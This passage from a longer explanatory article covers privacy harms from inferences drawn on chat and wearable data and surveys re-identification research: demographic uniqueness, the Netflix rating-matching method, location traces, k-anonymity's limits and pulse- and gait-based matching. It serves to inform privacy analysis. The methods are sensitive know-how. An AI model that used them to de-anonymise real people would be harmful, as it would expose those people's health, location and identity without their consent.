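| Income | 26.2 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Location | 29.5 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Occupation | 40.7 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Relationship status | 48.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |

Du and colleagues also tried AutoProfiler on 250 real, very active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments. It produced an average of 86 facts per person, more than half of them about sensitive matters such as health, family or past experiences, although fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier such as a name. In a related test on Twitter, a human needed roughly an hour per profile, while an automated profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, which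 is cheap enough that someone could profile every member of a large forum.

Helen's chats with an assistant are more private than Reddit comments, and probably more revealing. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a program that drew conclusions about them. They rated 215 of these conclusions and judged 77.2% accurate. Most felt more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." All the participants had volunteered, so people who guard their privacy more closely might have reacted more strongly.

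### Advertising and manipulation

An accurate inference causes harm only when somebody uses it, and advertisers have the longest record of doing so. An app's developer can pass data to an advertising company either by building in the company's software, which reports what the user does, or by uploading a list of customers for the company to find among its own users.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that Flo, a period-tracking app with more than 100 million users, had broken its promise to keep health data private. The FTC alleged that software built into the app let Facebook and Google, among others, learn when a user recorded a pregnancy. Flo settled the case. In 2025 a California jury found Facebook's owner, Meta, liable for collecting such data without users' consent.

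According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, compiled lists of users who had bought particular drugs, including some for heart disease and blood pressure. It then uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook and showed them health advertisements. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service, shows that disguising an identifier may not protect the person it belongs to. The FTC alleged that in 2017 the company uploaded the email addresses of nearly two million current and former clients to Facebook. BetterHelp hashed the addresses it disclosed, turning each one into a string of letters and numbers, but the same address always produces the same string. Facebook could therefore hash its own users' addresses, look for matches, and learn which users had sought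 therapy. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million.

Users seem to care a good deal about who receives an inference. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with the chatbot company using an inference to improve conversations at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The researchers note that OpenAI has already introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations.

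A seller who can infer what Helen wants may also infer when she is easiest to persuade, and use that to manipulate her. For example, a system might learn that she buys more readily after a bad night's sleep, and wait for one before offering her a new watch. Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* that companies will come to trade in such forecasts of what people are about to do, much as they now compete for attention. An assistant could infer a user's plans from conversation, sell that information to the highest bidder and then steer the user towards the bidder's product.

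Their evidence is mostly what technology companies say they want to build. For example, in 2023 OpenAI asked organisations for data that "expresses human intention" to train its models. This shows an interest in intent, but not that anyone sells it in the way they describe.

There is some evidence that companies could time advertisements to people's moods. In 2017, The Australian newspaper reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser it could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported that advertisements matched to people's personality led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics replied that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each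 advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. No public case appears to show a company using data from a watch to target someone at a vulnerable moment.

### Wrong inferences and police access

Wrong inferences can do more harm than right ones, because the person affected has no reason to expect them. Monteiro and colleagues' program made several kinds of mistake. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the program treated a detail of the job as a fact about that person. When another asked about something once, the program described it as a habit. An employer or insurer who saw only the conclusion could not tell that it was wrong.

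*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022), a New York Times article, describes how a father in San Francisco lost his Google account. In 2021 a nurse asked the family for photos of their son's infection before a video appointment. The photos were backed up to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse material. Google closed the account, which held the father's email, contacts and photos. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

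Zufferey and colleagues list insurers, employers and governments among those that might want to draw conclusions from fitness-tracker data, and some US companies already give staff trackers in health programmes. There appears to be no documented case of an insurer or employer rejecting someone because of a mistaken inference from a watch's data. This is only mildly reassuring, since rejected applicants seldom learn the full reasons.

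Police and courts can use the raw records as well as the inferences. In Nebraska in 2022, police investigating a teenager's abortion used a warrant to obtain her private Facebook messages with her mother, in which the two discussed abortion pills and their plans. Prosecutors used the messages against both of them, and a judge later sentenced the mother to two years in prison.

Such records can also expose a lie. In 2015, Richard Dabate of Connecticut told police that an intruder had shot his wife. Her Fitbit had recorded her walking for about an hour after the time he gave for the shooting, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022. The harm of police access therefore depends on what the law punishes and how carefully investigators use the data, whereas anonymisation would have obstructed both cases equally.

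### Self-censorship

People may change their behaviour even if nobody looks at their data. If Helen suspects that a question about drinking could reach an insurer, she may not ask it, and then she loses any help the answer would have given her.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) compared Wikipedia page views before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively US intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Views of articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply afterwards. Fear of being watched is a natural explanation, since reading these articles was legal, but page views cannot show why any particular reader stayed away. No comparable measurement seems to exist for AI assistants.

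A promise of anonymity may reduce self-censorship if users believe it. If they do not, even perfect anonymisation would leave the harm in place.

### Other people and new owners

Helen's data includes information about other people, none of whom agreed to her provider's terms. Friends appear in her photos, and when she pastes in a message from her sister to ask how to answer it, she also reveals her sister's divorce to the assistant. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, warns that people can use these models to extract sensitive facts about bystanders. According to the paper, only 5.8% of published work studies this sort of indirect inference.

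The Cambridge Analytica scandal is the best-known example of one person's consent exposing others. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz that gave its maker access to their data and their friends' data. Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used such data to profile US voters. Nearly all of those 87 million people had never installed the quiz and had no chance to refuse. No one has proven that the profiles changed anyone's vote.

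The data may also pass to a company that the user never chose. Character.AI, whose users have long conversations with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), officials from most US states objected to the sale of the chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court still has to approve it. When it announced the result, the company said that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

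Removing names from the chats would not have solved the problem, because the buyer is taking over a working service and must know which chats belong to which account. Users who log in the day after the sale expect to find the same companion and the same conversation. The sale is not evidence of misuse, and the new owner may well treat the data carefully, but users' protection now depends on the promises and finances of a different company from the one they confided in.

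### Which harms need a name

These harms differ in whether the wrongdoer has to know who the user is.

| Harm | Is the user's name needed? | What the wrongdoer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to advertisers | No | An advertising ID or a hashed email address |
| Manipulation timed to a person's state | No | A way to reach the person, such as an app |
| Self-censorship | No | Nothing, if the user fears being watched |
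| Wrong decision by the service itself | No | Control of the account |
| Misuse by a new owner | No | The accounts and their contents |
| Exposure of other people | No | Details that identify the other person |
| Police or court action | Usually, in the end | A device or account to start from |
| Wrong decision by an employer or insurer | Yes | A record matched to an applicant |

Removing names therefore does little to prevent most of the harms in the table. Strict anonymisation would do more, because it would also remove the advertising ID or account code that lets someone reach the user. But it would not stop a company from applying patterns found in one group's data to other people. In the Lausanne students' data, late-night steps were linked to extraversion, and a company can apply that pattern to Helen's steps even though she was never in the study.

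### Logs that stay anonymous until someone escalates

The 2025 forum post *What If We Could Monitor Human Intent?* imagines a world one or two centuries from now in which everyone wears a device that reads brain signals and reduces them to "intent markers". The device keeps the thoughts themselves private. It scans politicians, judges and chief executives continuously, but reports ordinary people only when their markers cross a threshold for violence, abuse or large-scale fraud. A permanent ledger stores these reports and, as a safeguard, keeps each one anonymised unless the authorities legally escalate it.

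An entry of this kind is pseudonymous, not anonymous, because escalation can work only if somebody can restore the name. According to the post, people may also inspect their own flagged activity and challenge mistakes, which requires a link between the entry and the person. People would therefore stay anonymous only until the authorities took an interest in them. Since nobody can delete anything from the ledger, a false accusation would stay there permanently.

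US police have already done something similar with location data. They used geofence warrants to ask Google which phones had been near a crime. Google first supplied the locations under code numbers, and police then asked for the names behind the ones that interested them. In Florida, this process led police to Zachary McCoy, who had used an app to record his bicycle rides. He had passed a burgled house three times within an hour because it was on his usual loop. NBC News reported in 2020 that police dropped their demand for his identity after his lawyer challenged it in court. McCoy had become a suspect even though the first list identified him only by a code number.

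The post's author acknowledges many of the dangers, including self-censorship and false positives that "could ruin lives". The first commenter predicts that powerful people would scan everyone else but never submit to scans themselves. Employers would demand that applicants "consent", some churches would do the same, and abusive parents would scan their children without asking. Another commenter objects that churches and employers could demand people's Facebook passwords today and mostly do not. The author largely agrees with the first commenter and calls the predicted outcome likely unless people deliberately build in safeguards.

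The objection about passwords is fair, but more than twenty US states have passed laws against employers demanding them, so restraint is not the only explanation. Real attempts to detect intent also give the pessimists some support, since the US airport programmes screened passengers but not the officials who ran them.

### What users gain, and why it requires a link to them

Some of the benefits of collecting such data are substantial, so these risks don't mean that companies should stop. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) followed 419,297 people whose Apple Watches checked for an irregular pulse. Atrial fibrillation is a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke and often goes unnoticed. The watch alerted only 0.52% of the participants. Of the 450 who then wore a medical sensor and returned it, 34%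 had the disorder while wearing it. The study did not test whether the alerts prevented any strokes, but they gave some people a reason to see a doctor when they might otherwise have waited years.

Intent inference saves some disabled people a great deal of effort. People with advanced ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may have to type by looking at one letter after another. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the user enters little more than the first letter of each word, and a language model guesses the whole phrase from those letters and the conversation so far. Two users with ALS typed 29% to 60% faster than with their usual method. Even a 29% gain matters to someone who speaks this way all day, though two people are too few to show how much others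 would gain.

Ordinary users also find value in seeing what their data reveals. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues compared the list of inferences to a journal, because it showed patterns they had missed in the chats.

The system can provide these benefits only if it can link data to the right user. A warning about an irregular pulse has to reach the person whose pulse was measured. To claim a refund on Helen's television, her assistant needs her order number and probably her address. To remember next month that she dislikes timetable reminders, it has to store that preference in a record linked to her account. It needs the same link to correct a mistake or delete all her data when she asks.

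Helen could open the account under a false name. This would protect her from a casual reader, but the account would still gather all her records in one place, and her hospital file or payment card would soon reveal her real name. She could also send questions that need no history, such as when the next bus leaves a given stop, without any account. But the more an assistant does for her, the fewer of her requests she could send this way.

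This is why a promise of anonymity can cover only copies made for other purposes. If Helen reads that her data "is anonymised", she should ask which copy that means, because the original still has her name on it.

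## How few facts are enough to single out one person?

The pseudonymised copy of Helen's record still contains her birth date, sex and ZIP code. Researchers measure in bits how much each fact narrows the search for her.

### Counting in bits

A fact supplies one bit if it rules out half of the remaining candidates. Learning that K-7291 is a woman does roughly that. A fact that is true of one person in four supplies two bits, and one that is true of one person in eight supplies three. In general:

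bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of people for whom the fact is true)

Singling out one person among the 340 million in the United States takes about 28.3 bits of information, because halving 340 million about 28.3 times leaves one. The table shows the most bits Helen's three facts could supply, which assumes that every value is equally common.

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
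| Birth date | 27,740 (365 days × 76 years) | 14.8 |
| ZIP code | 33,233 | 15.0 |
| All three | 1.84 billion combinations | 30.8 |

There are more than five combinations for every American. If the population were scattered over them at random, about 83% of people would have one to themselves, and the rest would share theirs by chance.

Real people are spread much less evenly across ZIP codes. In 2007 figures compared by the digital-rights group EFF, Beverly Hills' 90210 had 21,733 residents and Louisville's 40203 had 452, so knowing that someone lives in 40203 supplies 5.6 more bits than knowing they live in 90210. Most people live in the crowded ZIP codes, which lowers the average number of bits per person. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the total for all three facts at 29.7 bits.

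Facts also supply less information when they overlap. A star sign supplies 3.6 bits by itself but adds nothing if the attacker already knows the birthday. Helen's levothyroxine prescription narrows the search less if the attacker already knows that K-7291 is a woman in her forties, because the drug is more common among women than men.

### Sweeney's 87% and Golle's 63%

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, showed in 1997 that birth date, sex and ZIP code can identify a person in data released without names. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave these three facts and the name for each of 54,805 voters, and she used it to find the hospital record of the state's governor, William Weld.

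Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. The share fell to 53% when the ZIP code was replaced with the town, and to 18% with the county.

Sweeney's 87% is probably too high because of how she counted. The census gave her the number of people in each ZIP code by age band. For ages 19 to 24, for example, there are 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted none. But if 4,000 people are spread at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 40% have one to themselves.

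Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with the 2000 census, which gave the number of males and females of each age in each ZIP area. Assuming that births are spread evenly over the year, he found that 63% of people were unique, compared with 61% in 1990. He could not fully explain the difference from Sweeney's result, but suspected that the 1990 data grouped ages too coarsely.

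Golle's paper also shows that coarsening works well on a short record. With only the month and year of birth, the share of people who are unique falls from 63% to 4.2%. With only the year, it falls to 0.2%, and the typical person under 50 shares sex, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 others. Reducing Helen's birth date to "1985" would therefore protect her well if the file contained nothing else about her.

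### Unique in the file, or in the population?

Companies often release records for only a sample of their customers. They can then argue that a match proves little, because someone outside the sample might fit the same description.

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this argument with an invented insurer that publishes 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian records. An employer finds exactly one record that fits its employee John Doe, a man in Berkeley born on 2 January 1968 who has breast cancer. But the record might belong to one of the other 99,000 customers or, if the employer doesn't know who insures Doe, to anyone in California.

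How plausible this is depends on how rare the description is. If a share *p* of people fit it, the chance that a given person is the only one among *n* people who does is:

chance of being unique = (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose that 90 women born in 1985 live in Helen's ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 89 has her birthday is (364/365)⁸⁹, or 78%. If one does, an attacker who picks between the two at random will be right half the time. Allowing for correct guesses, a match to Helen has an 89% chance of being correct.

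Rocher and his co-authors also estimated a 58% chance that Governor Weld was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had found the right record. If the hospital data had also shown that he had five children, the 77% would have risen to 99.8%.

For longer descriptions, nobody publishes the counts needed to work out *p*. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model on a sample of records. It used how common each answer was, and which answers tended to occur together, to estimate how rare any combination would be in the whole population. They tested it on 210 populations where they could check its estimates against actual counts. In the US census data, when the model trained on a 1% sample gave someone a more than 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time.

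The best-known result, from Rocher and colleagues, is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Their paper's abstract applies the figure to all Americans. An attacker would need to know all 15 attributes. Few individuals know that much about a stranger, but companies may. According to the paper, the data broker Experian sold access to a de-identified file with 248 attributes per household, covering 120 million Americans.

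### Four places and times

A phone produces thousands of facts about its owner, so an attacker has many more than 15 to choose from. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location to the nearest antenna and the time to the hour. Four of these times and places, picked at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

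Singling out one person among 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information. If one user in a thousand is near a given antenna in a given hour, each known time and place supplies about 10 bits, so two would almost be enough. In practice it takes a few more, because the information overlaps. Someone who is at home at ten in the evening, for example, is probably still there at eleven.

Coarsening the data does little to reduce uniqueness here, although it worked well for birth dates. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

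A study of phone users in Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, found a lower figure. Four points singled out nearly 75% of users, and more points raised this only to about 80%.

Two points can still single out most people in a file of a million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used three months of records and found that two points were unique to 86% of people in a sample of 200,000 and to about 70% in the full million. Some researchers have argued that results from smaller files would not hold in larger ones. Khaled El Emam, who studies the de-identification of health data, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a file of some 20 million. The paper tested his method, which predicts that the 86% would fall to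 30% in the full million. The method gives the lowest possible estimate because it assumes that everyone is either unique or shares their points with exactly one other person.

Farzanehfar and colleagues use a model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. The lower bound they could derive mathematically is only 22% for four points, but 87% for five. De Montjoye co-wrote both of these location studies and the work with Rocher, so independent checks such as the Shenzhen study are valuable.

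### How accuracy falls as the crowd grows

Most identification methods have been tested on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and it is hard to tell how they would perform on millions. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to predict this. It uses a measure called correctness, the average share of people a method identifies correctly. If a method cannot distinguish between four people, for example, it has a 25% chance of identifying each one correctly.

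The scaling law uses two numbers, the average number of bits of information a method obtains about a person and a measure of how unevenly those bits are spread, since some people have very rare features and others very common ones. Researchers can estimate both from small tests. For instance, if a method identifies the right person 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000, the law predicts 21% among 10,000.

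The team checked the law against 476 sets of results. When they used it to predict accuracy in a population ten times larger than the one tested, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact facts such as birth dates, 4 for records such as shopping baskets and phone locations, and 10 for noisier evidence such as faces and writing.

The law's forecasts vary widely with the kind of data. Using a single photo, a Google face-recognition program would pick the right person out of all 7.5 billion people then alive 62% of the time. A browser's technical settings would correctly identify 75% of 4 billion devices. Accuracy for writing style and the pattern of a phone's contacts drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. The writing result comes from a test on 500 writers with software that predates today's language models, which can use what people write about as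 well as how they write.

The second number is also why a total in bits is only a rough guide. Rocher and colleagues calculate that a method with an average of 40 bits could identify 99% of the world's people or only 45%, although people often say that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth. In the 45% case, a minority with extremely rare features raises the average, while many others still look alike.

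### How the Netflix matching worked

These studies count how many people a few facts would single out. An attacker also needs a way to find the right record when some of those facts are wrong. Two computer scientists at the University of Texas developed such a method using film ratings.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed all names, leaving only the ratings and their dates. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had published only a small sample and had altered some of the data.

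Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed that the attacker knows a few films the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. Their program first compares this information with every record in the dataset. A record scores points for each of those films it contains, and more points if the rating and date are close to the ones the attacker has.

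The program gives rarely rated films more weight because they rule out more people. The weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film. The table shows a simplified example with two candidate records.

| Film in the attacker's notes | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 150,000 | 0.084 | match | match |
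| Documentary | 900 | 0.147 | match | match |
| Obscure horror film | 60 | 0.244 | match | no match |
| Score | | | 0.475 | 0.231 |

Finally, the program checks whether the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores of all the records vary. If it is 0.05 here, the gap of 0.244 is almost five times as large, so the program accepts record A. Without the horror film, A and B would tie, and the program would report no match.

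This last check matters because some record always has the highest score, even when the target isn't in the file. Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. To test the check, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again. In most cases it correctly reported no match.

The program could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. For most of the rest, those two ratings and dates narrowed the 480,189 candidates to roughly eight.

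The alterations Netflix mentioned gave little protection. The researchers found two acquaintances' records in the file and compared them with the ratings on the acquaintances' Netflix pages. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record, and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

To show that an attacker could get the information needed to identify someone from public sources, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with Netflix records. For two users, the best-matching record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be chance. One of the matched records included films that the person had not rated publicly, and from these the researchers could guess his politics and religious views.

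### Why k-anonymity fails for long records

The standard defence against this kind of matching is k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others. The publisher does this by making values less precise or deleting them. The following file is 3-anonymous.

| Born | Sex | ZIP code | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–89 | female | 558 | levothyroxine |
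| 1980–89 | female | 558 | sertraline |
| 1980–89 | female | 558 | none |
| 1960–69 | male | 558 | metformin |
| 1960–69 | male | 558 | metformin |
| 1960–69 | male | 558 | metformin |

Someone who knows that Helen is in the file can tell only that one of the first three rows is hers. The three men's rows are also indistinguishable from one another, but all three list metformin, which doctors prescribe mainly for diabetes. Anyone who knows that a male neighbour born in 1964 is in the file therefore learns that he takes it. This is called attribute inference, and k-anonymity does not rule it out.

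Long records cause a more basic problem for k-anonymity, which requires the publisher to decide which columns an outsider might know. In the table these are birth year, sex and ZIP code. But in the Netflix file each film is effectively a column, and a colleague might know about any of them, so the publisher would have to make whole viewing histories identical within each group.

For most Netflix subscribers in the dataset, no other subscriber's list of films was more than half the same, even ignoring ratings and dates. Keeping only the most popular films would make the lists more alike, but 93% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 100, and removing those would discard the data most useful for training a recommendation system.

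Narayanan and Shmatikov looked back on this work in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019) and concluded that making a few attributes less precise no longer works when a file contains hundreds or thousands of observations per person. Phone logs and the heart-rate and movement records from a watch have that many.

### From a unique record to a name

Even when a record is unique, an attacker can identify the person only with another source that contains both their name and some of the same facts, and often there isn't one.

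Sweeney's team measured this gap with volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who publish their DNA and health details. Schneier (2013) reported in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter lists and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. Sweeney's lab reports in AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* that between 84% and 97% of the names were right. Golle estimated that these three facts single out about 63% of people, so many volunteers were probably unique but missing from the lists the team used.

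The gap is wider for location records. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) reviews an experiment in which John Krumm used two months of location traces from 172 drivers to estimate where each one lived, then looked up the addresses in a telephone directory. His best method correctly named nine drivers, or 5%. In a later comparison of seven matching methods, the best re-identified 20% of users, far fewer than the 95% in the phone study.

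One reason for the difference is that de Montjoye and his co-authors took their four points from the same records they were searching, so the points always matched. A real attacker has to use social media posts or other people's memories, which can give the wrong time or refer to a moment when the phone recorded nothing.

A fair test of identification also has to count failed attempts. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes a test in which people tried to identify users in search records anonymised under an EU law. Its main measure for targeted searches is the number of people correctly identified divided by the total number the testers looked for, including those for whom they found no likely match.

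### A year of Helen's phone

Suppose Helen's mobile provider gives researchers a year of phone activity from 200,000 users, with code numbers in place of names. Helen's record, labelled K-7291, shows which antenna area her phone was in and which apps she opened during each of the year's 8,760 hours.

Her record is almost certainly unique in the file, and knowing where she was during a handful of hours would probably be enough to pick it out. It is less certain that those hours make her unique in the population, since someone outside the file might have been in the same four places. But with a year of data, an attacker who finds two candidates can usually look for a fifth or sixth point to separate them.

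A longer record is also more likely to cover the time of any outside fact an attacker has about Helen, such as a photo she posted on holiday. It reveals her routine, which the attacker can match with another record of her life even if the two have no moment in common. Naini, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Where You Are Is Who You Are*, tested this kind of matching on up to 50,000 users and found that accuracy depended mainly on how long the data had been collected, how many people were in the file and how detailed it was. *Expanding the attack surface*, a more recent paper on an attack using location and grocery records, found that accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

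Whether anyone can put Helen's name to the record depends on what they already know. A stranger would have to find out who lives where the phone is kept at night, as Krumm did with limited success. A colleague already knows her name and might remember four places and times: the race she ran on 13 June, a dental appointment in March, a weekend in Chicago and an evening when she stayed at the office until ten.

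## Can heart rate and movement records be traced to a person?

A colleague who remembers where Helen was on four occasions can do much less with that knowledge if the file contains only pulse and movement records. To identify her records, an attacker usually needs another recording of her pulse or movement that is labelled with her name, and a way to tell that both recordings came from the same person.

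### From a heartbeat to a vector

The shape of an electrocardiogram (ECG) varies between people because their hearts differ in anatomy and in the paths that the electrical signal takes through the muscle. The pulse wave that a watch records with light also depends on the arteries and changes with age, weight and illness. Gait depends on leg length, weight, old injuries and habit. A motion sensor on the wrist records the rhythm of a person's gait and the swing of the arm.

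These differences are hard to capture in rules, so researchers usually train a neural network to find them. In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks who is wearing a smartwatch. It first filters out changes in the signal that are too slow or too fast to come from a heartbeat. It then cuts the recording into four-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, so that a beat at the edge of one window falls inside another. Finally, it rescales each window so that signal strength alone does not distinguish one wearer from another.

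A network can then turn each window into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the signal. OSullivan and Alam (2022), in *PhysioGait*, trained such a network on pairs of recordings of pulse, sweating and wrist movement. Two identical copies of the network each process one recording from a pair. Training adjusts the network to produce similar vectors when both recordings come from the same person and dissimilar ones when they don't.

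Suppose an attacker has a sample of Helen's pulse labelled with her name, and a file of three records without names. Real vectors usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three numbers per vector are enough to show the comparison.

| Recording | Vector | Distance from Helen's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's named sample | (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) | |
| K-7291 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.14 |
| K-5518 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.54 |
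| K-3305 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.88 |

The software calculates each distance by squaring the three differences, adding them and taking the square root. K-7291 is clearly the closest. But as with the Netflix records, some record is always closest, even if Helen isn't in the file. A careful attacker therefore sets a limit, say 0.3, and rejects any record whose distance is greater.

O'Sullivan and Alam's network recognised people with 89–93% accuracy, but their four datasets were small, ranging from five video gamers to 28 healthy adults.

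### Waveforms and per-minute averages

Most fitness apps share much less data than these methods use. The band that Shao and colleagues tested takes 25 readings a second through each of four light channels, or 6,000 values a minute. They found that accuracy held up at 25 readings a second but dropped sharply at 20. An app typically shares only the average heart rate for each minute. That average preserves nothing of the pulse's shape, just as a count of 110 steps in a minute does not show how Helen swung her arms.

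Per-minute records can still identify Helen, because over several days they reveal her routine. They can also match another recording made at the same time, as K-7291 matched R-118 during the race. Suppose that in any one minute, a tenth of the other runners have a heart rate close to Helen's. If the minutes were independent, only one runner in a million would have a heart rate close to hers for six minutes in a row. In practice, a runner's heart rate in one minute is a good predictor of the next, so narrowing the match that far takes more than six minutes, but the race lasted 54.

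Full waveforms recorded at the same moment can be matched even more quickly. *PPG as a Bridge* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to unlock rings, earphones and other small devices. When the owner unlocks a phone with their face, the phone films them for a few more seconds. Software extracts their pulse from slight changes in skin colour and compares it with the pulse measured by the other device. In a test with 33 people, the system was 95.5% accurate, averaged over genuine and false pairs. The average correlation was 0.83 between pulses from the same person and 0.50 between pulses from different people.

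The researchers wanted their system to reject an old recording of the owner's pulse, so it relies on the pattern of beats at that moment rather than on a lasting feature of the pulse. An attacker could in principle compare a video of Helen with an unnamed pulse recording in the same way, but only if both covered the same few seconds.

### What the 2023 review found

Most of the research tests whether a recording can be matched to another recording of the same person. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that identified people from wearable sensors. Of these, 57 reported how often the method picked the right person, and in all but four the rate was between 86% and 100%. About half of the studies reported how much data they needed, which ranged from 1 to 300 seconds. In one study, ten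 seconds of movement data from a wristband were enough to recognise all 30 participants. In another, 50 seconds of data recorded while people brushed their teeth were enough to identify 96% of 51 people.

The reviewers rated 64 of the studies as high quality and concluded that the risk of re-identification is high. But the attacker's task was easier in these studies than it would usually be, because the groups were small. All but four studies had fewer than 100 participants. The other four had 206 to 421 and gave similar results, but a watch company has far more customers than that.

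Most studies also recorded everyone in one session or left only a short gap between sessions, so they cannot show how well matching works as people age, fall ill or get fitter. In one exception, researchers gave 33 people clothing with a built-in ECG sensor for six weeks and identified them from ten heartbeats 96% of the time. Another team recognised firefighters almost perfectly after up to six months, but tested only five.

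In every study, the attacker also had a complete list of the participants and a sample from each. Matching a recording to someone on such a list is much easier than identifying who, out of everyone in the world, produced an unnamed recording. Chikwetu and colleagues found no study that attempted the harder task.

The review may also make identification look more reliable than it is, because it included only studies that had demonstrated identification or authentication. The range of 86–100% therefore describes published successes and does not show how often such attempts fail. Only four of the 72 studies used the light-based pulse sensor found in most smartwatches, compared with 17 that used brain waves.

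### False matches in a crowd

A method that produces few false matches in a small group can produce many in a large one. One study in the review identified 99.2% of 34 people from 30 seconds of movement while they typed. Suppose a method has a false-match rate of 0.1%, so it mistakes one stranger in a thousand for the target. In a group of 34, there are 33 strangers, so it would produce 0.033 false matches on average. Among a million people, it would produce about 1,000.

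The table shows how this affects an attacker who knows that Helen is in the file, assuming that her record always matches and that the attacker picks at random when several records match.

| People in the file | Expected false matches | Chance of picking Helen |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The method is the same in every row, so we can't tell from a test on 34 people whether it would work on a million. The scaling law by Rocher and colleagues gives a way to estimate from small tests how accuracy declines as the population grows. Real false-match rates can also be higher. Shao and colleagues report a rate of 0.48% for a four-second window, which would produce about 4,800 false matches among a million people.

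An attacker can improve these odds with more data. An hour-long pulse recording contains about 1,800 overlapping windows of that length, and combining them cancels out many random errors. Combining them helps less with strangers whose pulse really resembles Helen's, because the resemblance will appear in many of the windows.

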